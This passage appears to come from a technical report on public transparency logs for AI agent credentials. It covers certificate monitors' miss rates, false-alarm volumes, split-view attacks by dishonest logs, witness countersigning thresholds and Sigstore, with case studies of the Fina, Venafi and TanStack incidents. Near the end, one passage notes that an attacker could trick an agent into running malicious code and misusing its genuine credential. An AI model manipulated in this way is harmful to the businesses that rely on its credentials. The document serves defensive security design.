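Cert Spotter is somewhat stricter than Cloudflare's filter. A customer who registers a key must list the website names it may be used for, and Cert Spotter still sends an alert if the key appears in a certificate for any other name. A monitor for agents would probably need to record the whole order, including the agent's name, key, issuer, permissions and expiry date. If each order could match only one log entry, a second credential for the same key would also cause an alert, at least when the owner uses a new key for every renewal.

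Even this would not catch an intruder who places orders through the supplier's own system, because the order, the credential and the log entry would all match. The supplier would have to notice that it had credentials for more agents than it was running.

### How completely monitors find certificates

Most website owners rely on a monitoring company because the logs are too large for them to read. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* showed one log growing by 428,477 entries an hour, or about 10 million a day. Owners have to trust that their monitor finds every relevant entry, because a monitor that misses a rogue certificate looks the same as one with nothing to report.

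The most detailed measurement dates from early 2020, when Sun, Lin and colleagues tested six monitors over 52 days (*Certificate Transparency Revisited*, 2024). They chose 4,000 website domains at random from four bands of popularity and queried each monitor daily for all current certificates for each domain. They then pooled the answers, removed irrelevant certificates and checked which of the rest each monitor had failed to return. Without duplicates, the collection contained 964,050 certificates.

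| Monitor (2020) | Missed on at least one day | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0 |
| Google | 9.9% | 19,939 |
| Censys | 21.4% | 3,007 |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0 |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 517,837 |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 384,560 |

The percentages include certificates that a monitor found late, so they overstate how many it would have missed permanently. SSLMate and crt.sh eventually returned everything. About four-fifths of the certificates that SSLMate missed came from searches that ended in an error message, so the user would at least know to try again. Entrust and Facebook had more serious faults. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, and Facebook lost certificates when it split long results across pages. The percentages could also understate the misses, because the pooled list could not include a certificate that all six monitors had missed.

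Monitoring companies have disputed research of this kind. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion that Kimura (2023) began about an earlier study, SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, said that the study's researchers had read only the first page of Cert Spotter's results and had counted certificates that browsers would not accept. He also said they could not name one valid certificate that Cert Spotter had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the later finding that SSLMate eventually returned every certificate supports his defence.

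Delays matter more for agents than for websites. In the 2020 test, Google and SSLMate took up to two days to return nearly all their late certificates, crt.sh took six days and Censys took 15. A two-day delay is 48 times the lifetime of an agent credential that lasts an hour.

Newer evidence identifies particular weaknesses but gives no overall rate. In *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how five public monitors handled unusual characters, such as invisible ones. Differences in capitalization, which had defeated Entrust's search in 2020, did not affect any of the five. But SSLMate failed to return some certificates with special characters in the common name field. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari no longer use that field to identify a website, which limits the damage. Still, a corrupt issuer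 could deliberately use characters that a popular monitor is known to misread. Agent credentials with free-form descriptions would give it more places to put them.

Monitors also fall behind. Cloudflare's engineers relied on crt.sh, a free search service run by the CA Sectigo, to investigate the Fina certificates. Stradling's *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025) reports that in April 2025 crt.sh had a backlog of about 90 million entries from one log, while Cert Spotter had none. By July, *Poor Availability of Sectigo Logs* (2025) put crt.sh's backlogs at over 100 million entries for two other logs, which were available less than 90% of the time. In May 2026, Sectigo acknowledged in *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) that the service's servers were overloaded and that copies of its 68-terabyte database froze almost daily.

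An owner can reduce these risks by using two monitors that run on different software. It can also test the monitors by obtaining a harmless credential, leaving that credential out of its own records and timing the alert. Owners who run their own monitor can use the free version of Cert Spotter, which checks once a day whether it is falling behind. SSLMate's *certspotter(8)* warns that when an owner adds a domain, the program misses certificates already logged for that domain unless it rereads each log from the beginning, which takes days.

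### 480 alerts a day

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but they multiply the entries a monitor has to check. One proposed standard would give agents certificates that last an hour. An agent that renewed each certificate halfway through its life would get 48 a day, so a company with 10,000 agents would add 480,000 entries to the log each day. About 21 such companies would produce as many entries as the Sectigo log does now.

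A computer can easily compare 480,000 entries with a list of orders, but people have to investigate the entries that don't match. If the company's records are 99.9% complete, the other 0.1% of entries have no matching order, and the monitor sends 480 alerts a day. If each takes five minutes to investigate, that is 40 hours of work a day. The alert for a rogue credential would sit in the same queue, and the credential would have expired long before a person reached most of the alerts. To get down to one false alarm a day, the company would need matching orders for all but about two entries in every million.

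How bad this is depends on the cause of the mismatches. If ten agents are missing from the records, each produces 48 unexplained entries a day, which accounts for all 480. A monitor that groups alerts by agent would report ten problems, which one person could fix in a morning. If the mismatches come from random failures in the ordering system, they are spread across hundreds of agents and grouping hardly helps. Grouping is also risky because an impostor could use the name of an agent that is already causing false alarms.

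The company could avoid most random mismatches by requesting a credential only after it has saved the order, as Cloudflare does. It could also reuse each agent's key for a day, so that the monitor reports each unfamiliar key only once. But then 48 credentials would share a key, so the monitor could no longer treat a second credential for the same key as suspicious.

Email is too slow for hourly credentials. The supplier's monitor would have to warn relying parties automatically, which would then have to decide whether to stop dealing with the named agent. 480 false alarms a day would interrupt a lot of honest business.

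### Owners without an inventory

A small firm with three agents may have no list of their keys and nobody to read alerts. Hiring a monitor is not enough by itself. Someone still has to give it the list because, as Treitz points out, the monitor depends on what its customer knows.

The company that hosts the firm's agents is probably the best candidate to monitor the log. It creates their keys and orders their credentials, so it can keep the records without the firm's help, as Cloudflare does for websites. Cloudflare includes monitoring in every plan at no extra cost. But an intruder at the hosting company could order false credentials and record them as legitimate. If the host also issues the credentials, the firm depends on it to report its own misconduct. A second monitor outside the hosting company could send the firm a short weekly list of its agents, which an owner could check without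 technical staff.

A simpler method is to approve issuers instead of individual keys. Many website owners already publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, which lists the CAs that may issue certificates for their domain. Ayer's *You Can Now Use CAA to Auto-Authorize Certificates in Cert Spotter* describes an option that uses these records to decide which certificates need an alert. An attacker could plant a false record, so Cert Spotter emails the owner whenever a record changes. A list of approved issuers would have been enough to flag all twelve of Fina's certificates, since Cloudflare had no dealings with Fina. But this method cannot detect a false credential from the issuer the firm normally uses, because every credential from that issuer passes.

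Firms with neither a host nor a list would have to rely on a stranger noticing a false credential. A stranger noticed the Fina certificates only after more than 18 months, even though 1.1.1.1 is one of the best-known addresses on the internet and the certificates were full of obvious test names. A false credential for a small supplier's invoicing agent would look ordinary to anyone but the supplier.

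## Split views: when a log shows different histories to different people

A monitor can search only the entries that a log gives it. Cloudflare could have found Fina's certificates at any time, because the logs served the same entries to everyone who asked. A dishonest log could have shown those certificates to the intended victims and a list without them to Cloudflare. Version 2.0 of the CT standard, the IETF's *RFC 9162*, warns that a log can get around the standard's checks in this way. The attacker must control the issuer and either the log or its signing key, so the attack is most plausible for a government that can coerce both the issuer and the log, or for an intruder who has broken into both.

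### Two trees with valid proofs

The diagram shows the split view from the payment example, in which only the sixth of the eight entries differs. An asterisk marks each hash that changes as a result.

```
 Shown to the payment agent        Shown to the supplier's monitor

       root A                            root B
      /      \                          /      \
  h1234      h5678                  h1234      h5678*
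            /     \                           /      \
          h56     h78                      h56*      h78
         /   \                            /    \
       h5     h6                        h5      h6*
              |                                 |
       rogue credential                 harmless credential
```

The hashes h5, h78 and h1234 lead from the rogue credential to root A and from the harmless one to root B. The log has signed both roots. If both parties kept the old checkpoint of size four, the log sends h5678 to one and h5678* to the other as a consistency proof, and both proofs succeed.

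The log can never rejoin the two trees. If it grows to 16 entries, it has to extend tree A for the payment agent and tree B for the monitor, because no consistency proof can link root A to a tree with the harmless credential as its sixth entry. The log must therefore identify the payment agent every time the agent returns. If the agent connects from an unfamiliar network and gets tree B by mistake, the consistency proof fails.

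Until then, neither party can discover the split alone, so someone has to carry a checkpoint from one side to the other. If both checkpoints have size eight, their different roots prove the split. If one has size eight and the other size nine, the comparison needs a consistency proof, which the log can fail to supply. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) notes that a missing proof is not tangible evidence, so everyone who hears the accusation should request the same proof from the log. A monitor with a full copy of its own entries can do better by computing the root of its first eight entries and comparing it with root A. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) calls copying the whole log the simplest and least efficient way to catch a split view.

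### A receipt for an entry that was never added

An attacker can deceive a web browser without a second tree. An SCT is only a promise to add a certificate to the log, so a corrupt log can sign one for a rogue certificate and never add it. Everyone sees the same tree, so comparing checkpoints reveals no conflict. Treitz found no major browser that asks for an inclusion proof. The reasons are speed and privacy, since asking a log about a certificate tells the log's operator which website the user is visiting.

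Anyone who holds the SCT can expose the broken promise by requesting an inclusion proof after the maximum merge delay. However, the log may return an error, and Nordberg and colleagues warn that software may wrongly treat this as a temporary fault. The website's monitor cannot make the request because it never received the SCT.

A protocol for agents could rule out this variant by requiring each agent to present an inclusion proof and a checkpoint instead of a promise. The log would then have to put the rogue credential in some tree, and hiding it from monitors would require a full split view. Honest agents would have to wait for the next checkpoint before using a new credential, a short delay if the log publishes one every few seconds.

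### Logs that failed by accident

No deliberate split view of a CT log is publicly known, but several logs have produced conflicting or broken records by accident. Edgecombe (2016) reported that the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe had used one signing key for two logs (*Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*). Edgecombe submitted a certificate to the test log and received an SCT that browsers would have accepted as coming from the production log. More than 24 hours after the SCT's timestamp, the production log still did not contain the certificate. An attacker could have used the test log, which few people watched, to hide a rogue certificate.

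Izenpe shut down the test log and said the problem affected only one certificate under a trusted production root. Chrome removed the production log anyway. In the same discussion, Andrew Ayer of SSLMate argued that if an operator could excuse a conflicting checkpoint by attributing it to another log, such checkpoints would no longer prove anything.

The clearest case of a fork occurred in a log run by the security company Venafi. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ayer (2017) published two checkpoints, signed on 28 February 2017, that the log could not connect with a valid consistency proof. Venafi traced the inconsistency to an outage at Amazon's storage service, which had stopped the log's backups. A replacement server loaded a backup almost five hours old and signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries, which conflicted with the tree of 90,167 entries that the log had signed earlier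 that day. Nine monitors received the bad checkpoint in the roughly two minutes before Venafi stopped the server.

Ben Laurie, one of the designers of CT, argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that it now contained every certificate and that only their order had changed. Ayer replied that nobody can take back a signed checkpoint, so any monitor that came across this one later would raise an alarm. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team also favoured removal, out of concern that the log might have issued an SCT after the bad checkpoint and then lost the entry, which outsiders could not detect. Venafi answered that it had issued no SCTs in that interval.

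A log can also become corrupted without forking. In June 2021 Ayer's monitor computed a root from the entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and found that it did not match the signed root. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that a single bit had changed in the hash of one entry before the log signed the checkpoint. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash. In September 2025 IPng Networks, a small network operator, retired one of its logs about two weeks after launch because a software bug had put incorrect data in two places in the tree.

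Late entries are less serious than split views but harder for an operator to prevent. Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, found that a Sectigo log was taking about 28 hours to add entries. Katerbarg (2025), in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*, wrote for Sectigo that it would rather restrict submissions than risk more delays.

Monitors caught most of these faults because the log operators did not try to hide them. If a log had served a bad checkpoint to one payment agent and a good one to every monitor, the monitors would not have raised those alarms.

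### Gossip through websites

CT's designers meant to detect split views through gossip, in which parties exchange checkpoints or receipts until they find a conflict. Home routers and firewalls usually prevent browsers from contacting each other directly, so Nordberg and colleagues used websites as meeting points in their IETF draft, which set out three methods.

In the first, a browser saves the certificates and SCTs it receives from a website and sends them back on later visits. Someone intercepting the connection can discard them, but once the interception stops, the browser sends the rogue certificate to the real website, which can pass it to auditors, who check the behaviour of logs. The website learns little about the user, because it gets back only what the browser received for its domain.

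In the second method, browsers share the checkpoints they have seen with websites and collect others from them. Checkpoints don't name websites, but a malicious site could give one browser a rare checkpoint and use it to recognise that browser later. Under the draft, browsers would therefore ignore checkpoints more than 14 days old, and all checkpoints from logs that issue more than one an hour. At most 336 checkpoints per log would then be in circulation. The hourly limit would work badly for agents, because a one-hour credential might expire before the first checkpoint that includes it is issued.

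In the third, the browser sends everything directly to an auditor that the user trusts. This effectively gives the auditor the user's browsing history, and Nordberg and colleagues expected few people to agree to it. They thought it suited web crawlers, which have no user whose privacy needs protecting. A company's payment agent is in a similar position, although the auditor would still learn who the company's suppliers are from the agent's receipts.

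Eric Rescorla reviewed the draft for the IETF in October 2017 and did not consider its methods viable. The draft relied on website operators to install new software, whereas the rest of CT assumed they would do almost nothing. It also told browsers to fetch proofs through intermediaries such as the Tor anonymity network, which Rescorla thought most browsers could not use. In a second review, Barnes (2017) suggested that auditors exchange checkpoints with each other on a fixed schedule, so that detecting a split would not depend on chance or on websites. In a talk at the next IETF meeting, also called *Gossiping in CT*, Nordberg knew of two auditing programs that used parts of the draft but no browser that had implemented it. The draft never became a standard.

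Academic proposals ran into similar obstacles. *Efficient Gossip Protocols* would have carried checkpoints in ordinary traffic between browsers and web servers. Even an attack on a whole country would be exposed as soon as one participating browser reached a participating server beyond the attacker's interception. But *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) objects that a large share of web servers would have to change, and that servers could use the exchanged data to track visitors.

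*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers collect the checkpoints that pass through them unencrypted. This would require changes to networks but no action from browsers. A log operator who could not tell which users were behind which router would struggle to keep conflicting histories from reaching the same router. *Think Global, Act Local* has clients exchange checkpoints only with a small set of witnesses, which can stop a split view before anyone relies on it.

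In a formal analysis, Treitz showed that gossip about checkpoints can prove a log dishonest but cannot establish whether the CA was involved, because checkpoints contain hashes and no CA signatures. In the payment example, roots A and B would show that the log had misled somebody, but not that the supplier was the target. To establish that, the payment agent has to keep the rogue credential, which carries the issuer's signature.

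### Chrome's sample of receipts

Google instead used Chrome to check that logs contain the certificates they issued SCTs for. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a system in which volunteers' browsers upload a random sample of the certificates and SCTs they encounter for Google to check against the logs. It began in 2021 with people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced security setting. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) then announced a plan to include everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing protections.

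By default, Chrome first looks up part of a hash, which is meant to match many entries so that Google cannot tell which one the browser has seen. Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the website's name only if Google should know the entry but does not, as DeBlasio explained in 2023 in the discussion *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). Treitz's analysis found that this can hold both a dishonest log and a dishonest CA to account, because the auditor receives the certificate as well as the log's broken promise to include it. For this to work, the auditor must be honest and know which certificates are genuine.

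Replying to Lehmkuhl (2024) in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Chris Thompson of the Chrome team said that Chrome checks one connection in 10,000 and that a browser on the default setting sends at most three full reports in its lifetime. Treitz gives the chance that Chrome checks at least one of an attacker's n connections using unlogged certificates as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that Chrome checks any one connection. With p at one in 10,000, that chance reaches 50% after about 7,000 connections.

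In the DigiNotar attack, the false Google certificate reached almost 300,000 network addresses. One connection from each would have produced about 30 checks on average, so detection would have been almost certain if the reports had got through. But the attacker was intercepting traffic to Google and might have blocked the reports for as long as the victims stayed on the same network.

DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system catches accidental faults in logs but is not effective against a targeted attack. It detected the late entries in Sectigo's log. The rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to offer more protection, but privacy concerns prevent that. Lehmkuhl pointed out that most visits go to popular websites, so Google could often narrow a partial hash down to about two likely certificates. DeBlasio accepted the criticism but considered the loss of privacy small at the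 current rate.

Private information retrieval would let browsers search Google's records without revealing what they are looking for, but it needs a lot of computation. Cloudflare Research estimates that a new way of issuing web certificates could cut the number of checks needed by a factor of 1,000, which would make the technique practical.

Chrome's auditing led Google to drop its requirement that every certificate have an SCT from a log Google ran. The requirement was meant to ensure that at least one SCT came from a log Google trusted. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, reports that the change came in April 2022, once auditing was in place.

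Sampling works poorly for agents because an impostor who needs one $50,000 transfer connects only once, and a 0.01% risk of detection is too small to deter them. The payment agent would have to check every credential, or at least every one behind a large payment, before sending the money.

### Countersigning each checkpoint

Witnesses let clients make such a check without contacting the log. In 2015, Syta and colleagues proposed that clients accept a statement from an authority only after a large and varied group of witnesses has countersigned it. Their scheme, CoSi (short for collective signing), arranges the witnesses in a tree. Each witness combines its signature with those from the branches below, so the client receives one compact joint signature. A prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. The client contacts nobody to check the signature, so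 it does not reveal whom it is dealing with.

Later systems use fewer witnesses and a simpler procedure. Sigsum, a log for software signatures, built a variant of the idea into its design. The protocol now in common use comes from C2SP, a project that publishes cryptographic specifications. Under its *tlog witness* specification, the log sends each new checkpoint to the witnesses with a consistency proof, and they return timestamped signatures if the proof is valid. The log adds the signatures it has collected to the checkpoint. An agent can then present its credential, an inclusion proof and the countersigned checkpoint, and the payment agent can check everything offline.

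Seven separate signatures take about 450 bytes with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. They would take about 17 kilobytes with ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which would be a noticeable overhead for an agent checking thousands of credentials a minute.

The timestamp on a witness's signature helps a monitor detect when a log is withholding new entries from it. Suppose the log gives the payment agent the new checkpoint of size eight but keeps giving the monitor an old one of size five. The two checkpoints are consistent, so this is not a split view, but the monitor never receives the sixth entry. An honest witness that has signed the checkpoint of size eight will not sign the older one with a new timestamp. If the monitor accepts only signatures from the last few minutes, it will notice that the log has apparently stopped.

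Because witnesses do not read the entries, they can detect a fork but not a damaged or false entry. A witness would have refused Venafi's bad checkpoint if it had already signed the larger tree. It would probably have countersigned the damaged Yeti checkpoint, because the tree above the damaged hash was internally consistent. Only a monitor that downloaded the certificates could have detected the fault.

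### How many witnesses must cheat

Each relying party needs a rule for how many countersignatures are enough. Suppose there are n witnesses and a checkpoint needs signatures from k of them. A split view needs two conflicting checkpoints, and therefore 2k signatures. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must have signed both checkpoints, which an honest witness would not do.

With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, a log needs 14 signatures to get two conflicting trees accepted, so at least four witnesses must cheat by signing both. The log could show tree A to three of the honest witnesses and tree B to the other three, and get the remaining signatures from the four dishonest ones. With a threshold of five, the log needs only ten signatures, so five honest witnesses can sign tree A and the other five can sign tree B without any witness breaking a rule.

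| Signatures required, out of 10 | Witnesses that must cheat | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each extra signature required forces an attacker to corrupt two more witnesses to create a split view, but it also means that one fewer can be offline before the log stops. Requiring seven signatures from ten witnesses is sensible, because any three witnesses can fail or turn dishonest without stopping the log or making a split view possible. In general, tolerating f such witnesses takes at least 3f + 1 witnesses in total.

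The monitor can apply a stricter rule than the payment agent because its checks don't delay payments. If the agent requires five signatures and the monitor nine, the total is again 14 and four witnesses must cheat. When two witnesses are offline, the monitor has to wait, but payments continue.

The calculation assumes that the agent and the monitor choose from the same ten witnesses. If the agent trusts one group and the monitor an entirely different one, the log can show tree A to the first group and tree B to the second, even if every witness is honest. This could easily happen if thousands of companies each draw up their own list. To prevent this, issuers or industry bodies would have to publish a common list, and monitors would have to read only checkpoints that meet its rule.

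A witness that loses its records also counts as dishonest. If an operator restores a witness from an old backup, as Venafi did with its log, the witness has no record of what it has signed since the backup and may countersign the other tree, even if the operator is honest.

### Shared owners, countries and software

A witness threshold gives less protection when one company runs several witnesses, because an attacker has fewer people to bribe, hack or threaten. Suppose a relying party requires signatures from seven of ten witnesses. To show two histories, a log then needs at least four witnesses to sign both. If one company runs four of the ten, a single administrator or court order can supply all four double signatures. A relying party can reduce this risk by counting companies instead of witnesses. If five companies run two witnesses each, two corrupt companies can defeat the seven-witness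 threshold. If the rule instead requires signatures from four of the five companies, three must cheat.

The countries where witnesses operate matter in the same way when the attacker is a government. A government that can secretly order an issuer to sign a false credential can probably also give orders to the log and to every witness in its territory, so witnesses with ten different owners in one country would offer little protection against it.

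Some existing witnesses share an owner or depend on the same software. transparency.dev describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, purpose-built machines that volunteers keep in different parts of the world. This distribution makes the volunteers harder to coerce. But TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network, so transparency.dev counts it as a single "reputational unit". TrustFabric also developed OmniWitness, which IPng Networks uses for its own witnesses. A bug in how OmniWitness checks consistency proofs could make witnesses with different owners accept the same bad checkpoint.

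### The witness network in 2026

Several organisations now run witnesses that follow the C2SP protocol, including Google, IPng Networks and Geomys, a company that maintains open-source security software. The Witness Network, a shared project, publishes lists of logs sorted by how mature the service is. Witnesses load these lists automatically, so the operator of a new log can apply once instead of negotiating with every witness.

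Most of what Google and IPng Networks offered in April 2026 was still for testing. Google had a development witness, which it might reset without notice, and a staging witness, which it monitored without having engineers on call. Its production witness was not ready. IPng Networks ran one witness for testing and one for staging, and promised to support the testing witness until December 2029.

Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness runs the latest development software and is fairly likely to encounter bugs. It also shares a machine with the company's production CT logs, including Tuscolo. An intruder who took over the machine might control both the witness and the logs, so the witness could add little assurance about those logs.

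Witnesses have also countersigned checkpoints from working logs, including the Go programming language's database of software packages and Sigstore's log of software signatures. For web certificates, browsers require SCTs but not countersignatures.

The load on a witness depends on how many logs it serves and how often each one publishes. The volume of agent credentials would matter less, because one countersigned checkpoint can cover thousands of new entries. IPng Networks limits its testing witness to ten requests a second, enough for 600 logs that publish once a minute.

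Reliability is a bigger concern. If a payment agent requires seven of ten countersignatures and four staging witnesses fail over a weekend, the log cannot produce a checkpoint that the agent will accept. Within an hour, the payment agent would start rejecting agents whose credentials last an hour. Google invites operators who need guaranteed availability to contact it, so a log for agent credentials could try to negotiate this. It would need similar agreements with several other companies, preferably in different countries, before a threshold of seven offered much assurance.

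## Sigstore: public logs for short-lived certificates

Sigstore is an open-source project that runs a free service for signing software. Its certificate authority, Fulcio, issues certificates that typically last about ten minutes, according to the consultancy Improving. One public log records the certificates, and another, called Rekor, records the signatures that people and programs make with them. Sigstore lists Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, which all distribute open-source software, among the services that adopted Sigstore signatures in 2024 and 2025.

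Fulcio's certificates resemble agent credentials more than web certificates do. They expire quickly, and software requests many of them automatically. Fulcio relies on a login provider, such as Google or GitHub, to confirm who is asking. An issuer of agent credentials would often also need to rely on a company's login system to confirm which agents belong to the company.

### How Sigstore signs a file

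Developers traditionally signed software with a private key that they kept for years and could lose or leak. Sigstore creates a new key for each signature and ties it to a login. It uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a user's login to another. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the process for a person, and it works in much the same way for an automated build:

1. The developer logs in to a provider, which returns a login token, a signed statement of who has logged in. An automated build receives a token that names its workflow, the script that builds and publishes the software.
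2. A signing program, such as Sigstore's own Cosign, creates a key pair and sends Fulcio the public key and the token.
3. Fulcio checks the token, copies the identity from it into a precertificate and submits this to a CT log. The log returns an SCT, which Fulcio puts into the final certificate.
4. The program signs the file with the private key, which it then discards.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which records them and returns a signed timestamp.

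The relying party is whoever installs the file. Their software checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio, names the identity expected for that file and is in the CT log. It also checks that Rekor has recorded the signature and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone installs the file, but the timestamp shows that it was valid when the developer signed.

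A signature that passes these checks shows that someone logged in under the right name, but not that this person should have been able to log in or that the file is safe.

### What each log can expose

According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio must publish every certificate to the CT log, and relying parties must reject any that are missing. The owner of an identity can find a rogue certificate for it in this log even if nobody has signed anything with the certificate yet.

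Misuse of a genuine certificate would show up only in Rekor. Suppose malware on a developer's computer copies the private key before Cosign discards it, and signs a second file while the certificate is still valid. The CT log contains nothing unusual, because the developer did request the certificate, but Rekor contains a second signature, for a file that the developer does not recognise.

Agent credentials would need both kinds of log for the same coverage. An agent would keep its private key for as long as its credential lasted and might use it hundreds of times. If a thief copied the key, a log of credentials would not show the theft, because the thief would not need a new credential. A log of everything the agent signed would reveal the theft, but it would also show outsiders how often and when the company does business.

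*Speranza* (2023), a proposal for more private software signing, attributes Sigstore's limited uptake partly to developers' complaints about having to make public the identity they log in with.

### A compromised Fulcio or login provider

An intruder who controlled Fulcio could issue a certificate for any identity without a login, but would have to log it for relying parties to accept it. The log entry would look normal because it would contain the correct name and usual login provider of the identity's owner. The owner could recognise it as rogue only by knowing that no one had requested a certificate at that time. A developer who signs one release a month can easily check this, but a company whose builds sign hundreds of files a day has to compare the log with its own records automatically, as *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*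 (2026) recommends.

Sigstore runs both Fulcio and the CT log that records its certificates. An intruder who took over both could present a split view. The two-operator rule reduces this risk on the web, but Sigstore depends on monitors that compare what they have seen. If someone detects a compromise, Sigstore can replace Fulcio's key with approval from three of its five offline keyholders.

A compromised login provider would do similar damage even if Fulcio worked as designed. Fulcio treats a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, so an intruder at the provider could obtain genuine certificates for any account there. The log entries would look the same as those from a compromised Fulcio. The provider's records might help tell the two apart, since a certificate from a compromised Fulcio would have no matching login, but an intruder at the provider could forge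 those records too.

Relying parties can limit the damage by naming the login provider they expect as well as the person or workflow. A false token from one provider then can't be used to impersonate an identity at another. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes requiring a set number of independent checks to agree on a signer's identity, and reports that a prototype built on Sigstore added little overhead. An issuer of agent credentials could similarly ask both the supplier's login system and the company that hosts its agents to confirm each request, so that a thief would have to compromise both.

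### A stolen login token at TanStack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker stole login tokens from TanStack, whose JavaScript packages developers download millions of times a week. TanStack publishes its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated workflows. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker planted malicious code in a store of files that several workflows shared. When the release workflow loaded these files, the code copied the workflow's login token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, in two batches about six minutes apart.

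The packages carried valid provenance, meaning signed statements of where and how they were built. Kurmi (2026) reports in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the malware used the stolen token to get a signing certificate from the public Fulcio service, and also used Rekor. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for software provenance, found that the statements named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Nobody could distinguish them from those on legitimate packages.

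A monitor that looked only for unfamiliar identities would therefore have found nothing wrong. But TanStack's own records showed that both runs of the release workflow had failed their tests and skipped the publishing step, even though new packages appeared on npm. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A monitor that matched signatures in Rekor against completed releases could have done the same, because TanStack had not completed any.

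TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers. It says the first public report came about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, although its own timeline suggests 25 to 30. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack admitted it was lucky. If the malware had not broken the tests, the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

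Two later attacks left even less for a monitor to find. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code without review. Red Hat's own workflows then built and published at least 32 packages from it. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar attack on the AsyncAPI project in July, in which the attacker used a bot's stolen access token to add code to branches that trigger automatic publishing. In both cases the provenance was valid and accurate, because the genuine workflow had built the packages. To detect the fraud, the owners would have had to check whether anyone had approved each package's source code.

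The table compares what each failure would leave in the logs.

| What the attacker controls | Fulcio's CT log | Rekor | How the owner could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulcio | A certificate the owner never requested | Any signature made with it | No matching release, and no matching login |
| The login provider | A certificate the owner never requested | Any signature made with it | No matching release; login records may be false |
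| A workflow's login token | A genuine certificate for the right workflow | A signature on the attacker's file | The workflow did not complete a release |
| The source code | A genuine certificate for the right workflow | A signature on a file the workflow built | Nobody approved the code |

SLSA recommends keeping signing secrets out of reach of the build's own code. The same precaution would suit AI agents, which run code and read text from outsiders. If the hosting platform requested credentials on an agent's behalf, an attacker who tricked the agent into running malicious code could not steal its login token. The attacker might still get the agent to misuse its genuine credential, which a log of credentials would not show.

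### Rekor v2

Sigstore released a redesigned Rekor for general use on 10 October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* presents the redesign mainly as a way to make the log cheaper and simpler to run, but several changes also affect how well the log can expose fraud.

The new version stores its Merkle tree as static tiles, like the newer CT logs. Sigstore also splits it into successive logs, called shards, each with its own web address. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the shards as yearly. Sigstore freezes an old shard after opening a new one, which keeps each shard to a manageable size. Monitors have to switch to each new address, because a monitor that kept reading a frozen shard would find no new entries and might report no problems.

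Rekor v2 takes a few seconds to respond to a submission because it waits until it has added the entry. It then returns an inclusion proof instead of a promise like an SCT.

Timestamps now come from a separate service. In the first version, an intruder who controlled Rekor could backdate a timestamp and make a signature from an expired certificate look valid. In the new version, the intruder would have to compromise the timestamp service instead. Sigstore runs a public one, but users can choose another.

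The new version accepts two types of entry, one for files and one for statements about files, such as their provenance. It drops nine others, so monitors have fewer formats to interpret.

Witnessing was not ready for the October release. Sigstore enabled it in version 2.0.1 of the software on 10 November 2025. That version did not itself make relying parties require countersignatures.

Most new signatures still go to the old log. Sigstore had planned to make Rekor v2 the default, but later decided to keep the first version as the default on its public service "for the foreseeable future". The new log requires changes to signing and checking programs, and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more, so Sigstore hopes to avoid disrupting its users twice. Projects can already opt in to the new log.

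According to Sigstore's *Rekor*, the public service for the first version has an availability target of 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. That much downtime is tolerable for software releases, but not for hourly agent credentials that depend on a single log.

### Searching Rekor by identity

An owner needs to search the log for a name to find false signatures. The first version of Rekor had a search index, but Sigstore maintained it only on a best-effort basis and left it out of Rekor v2. Sigstore plans a separate search service whose answers users can verify. Until that service is available, monitors have to read every entry.

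NVIDIA adopted Rekor v2 to monitor signatures for its AICR project, which signs releases through an automated workflow. It wanted to find any signature in the workflow's name that did not come from a release. The old index could not search for the name in a workflow's certificate, so NVIDIA would have had to read the whole log. Based on its measurements, reading one day's entries would have taken about 50 days.

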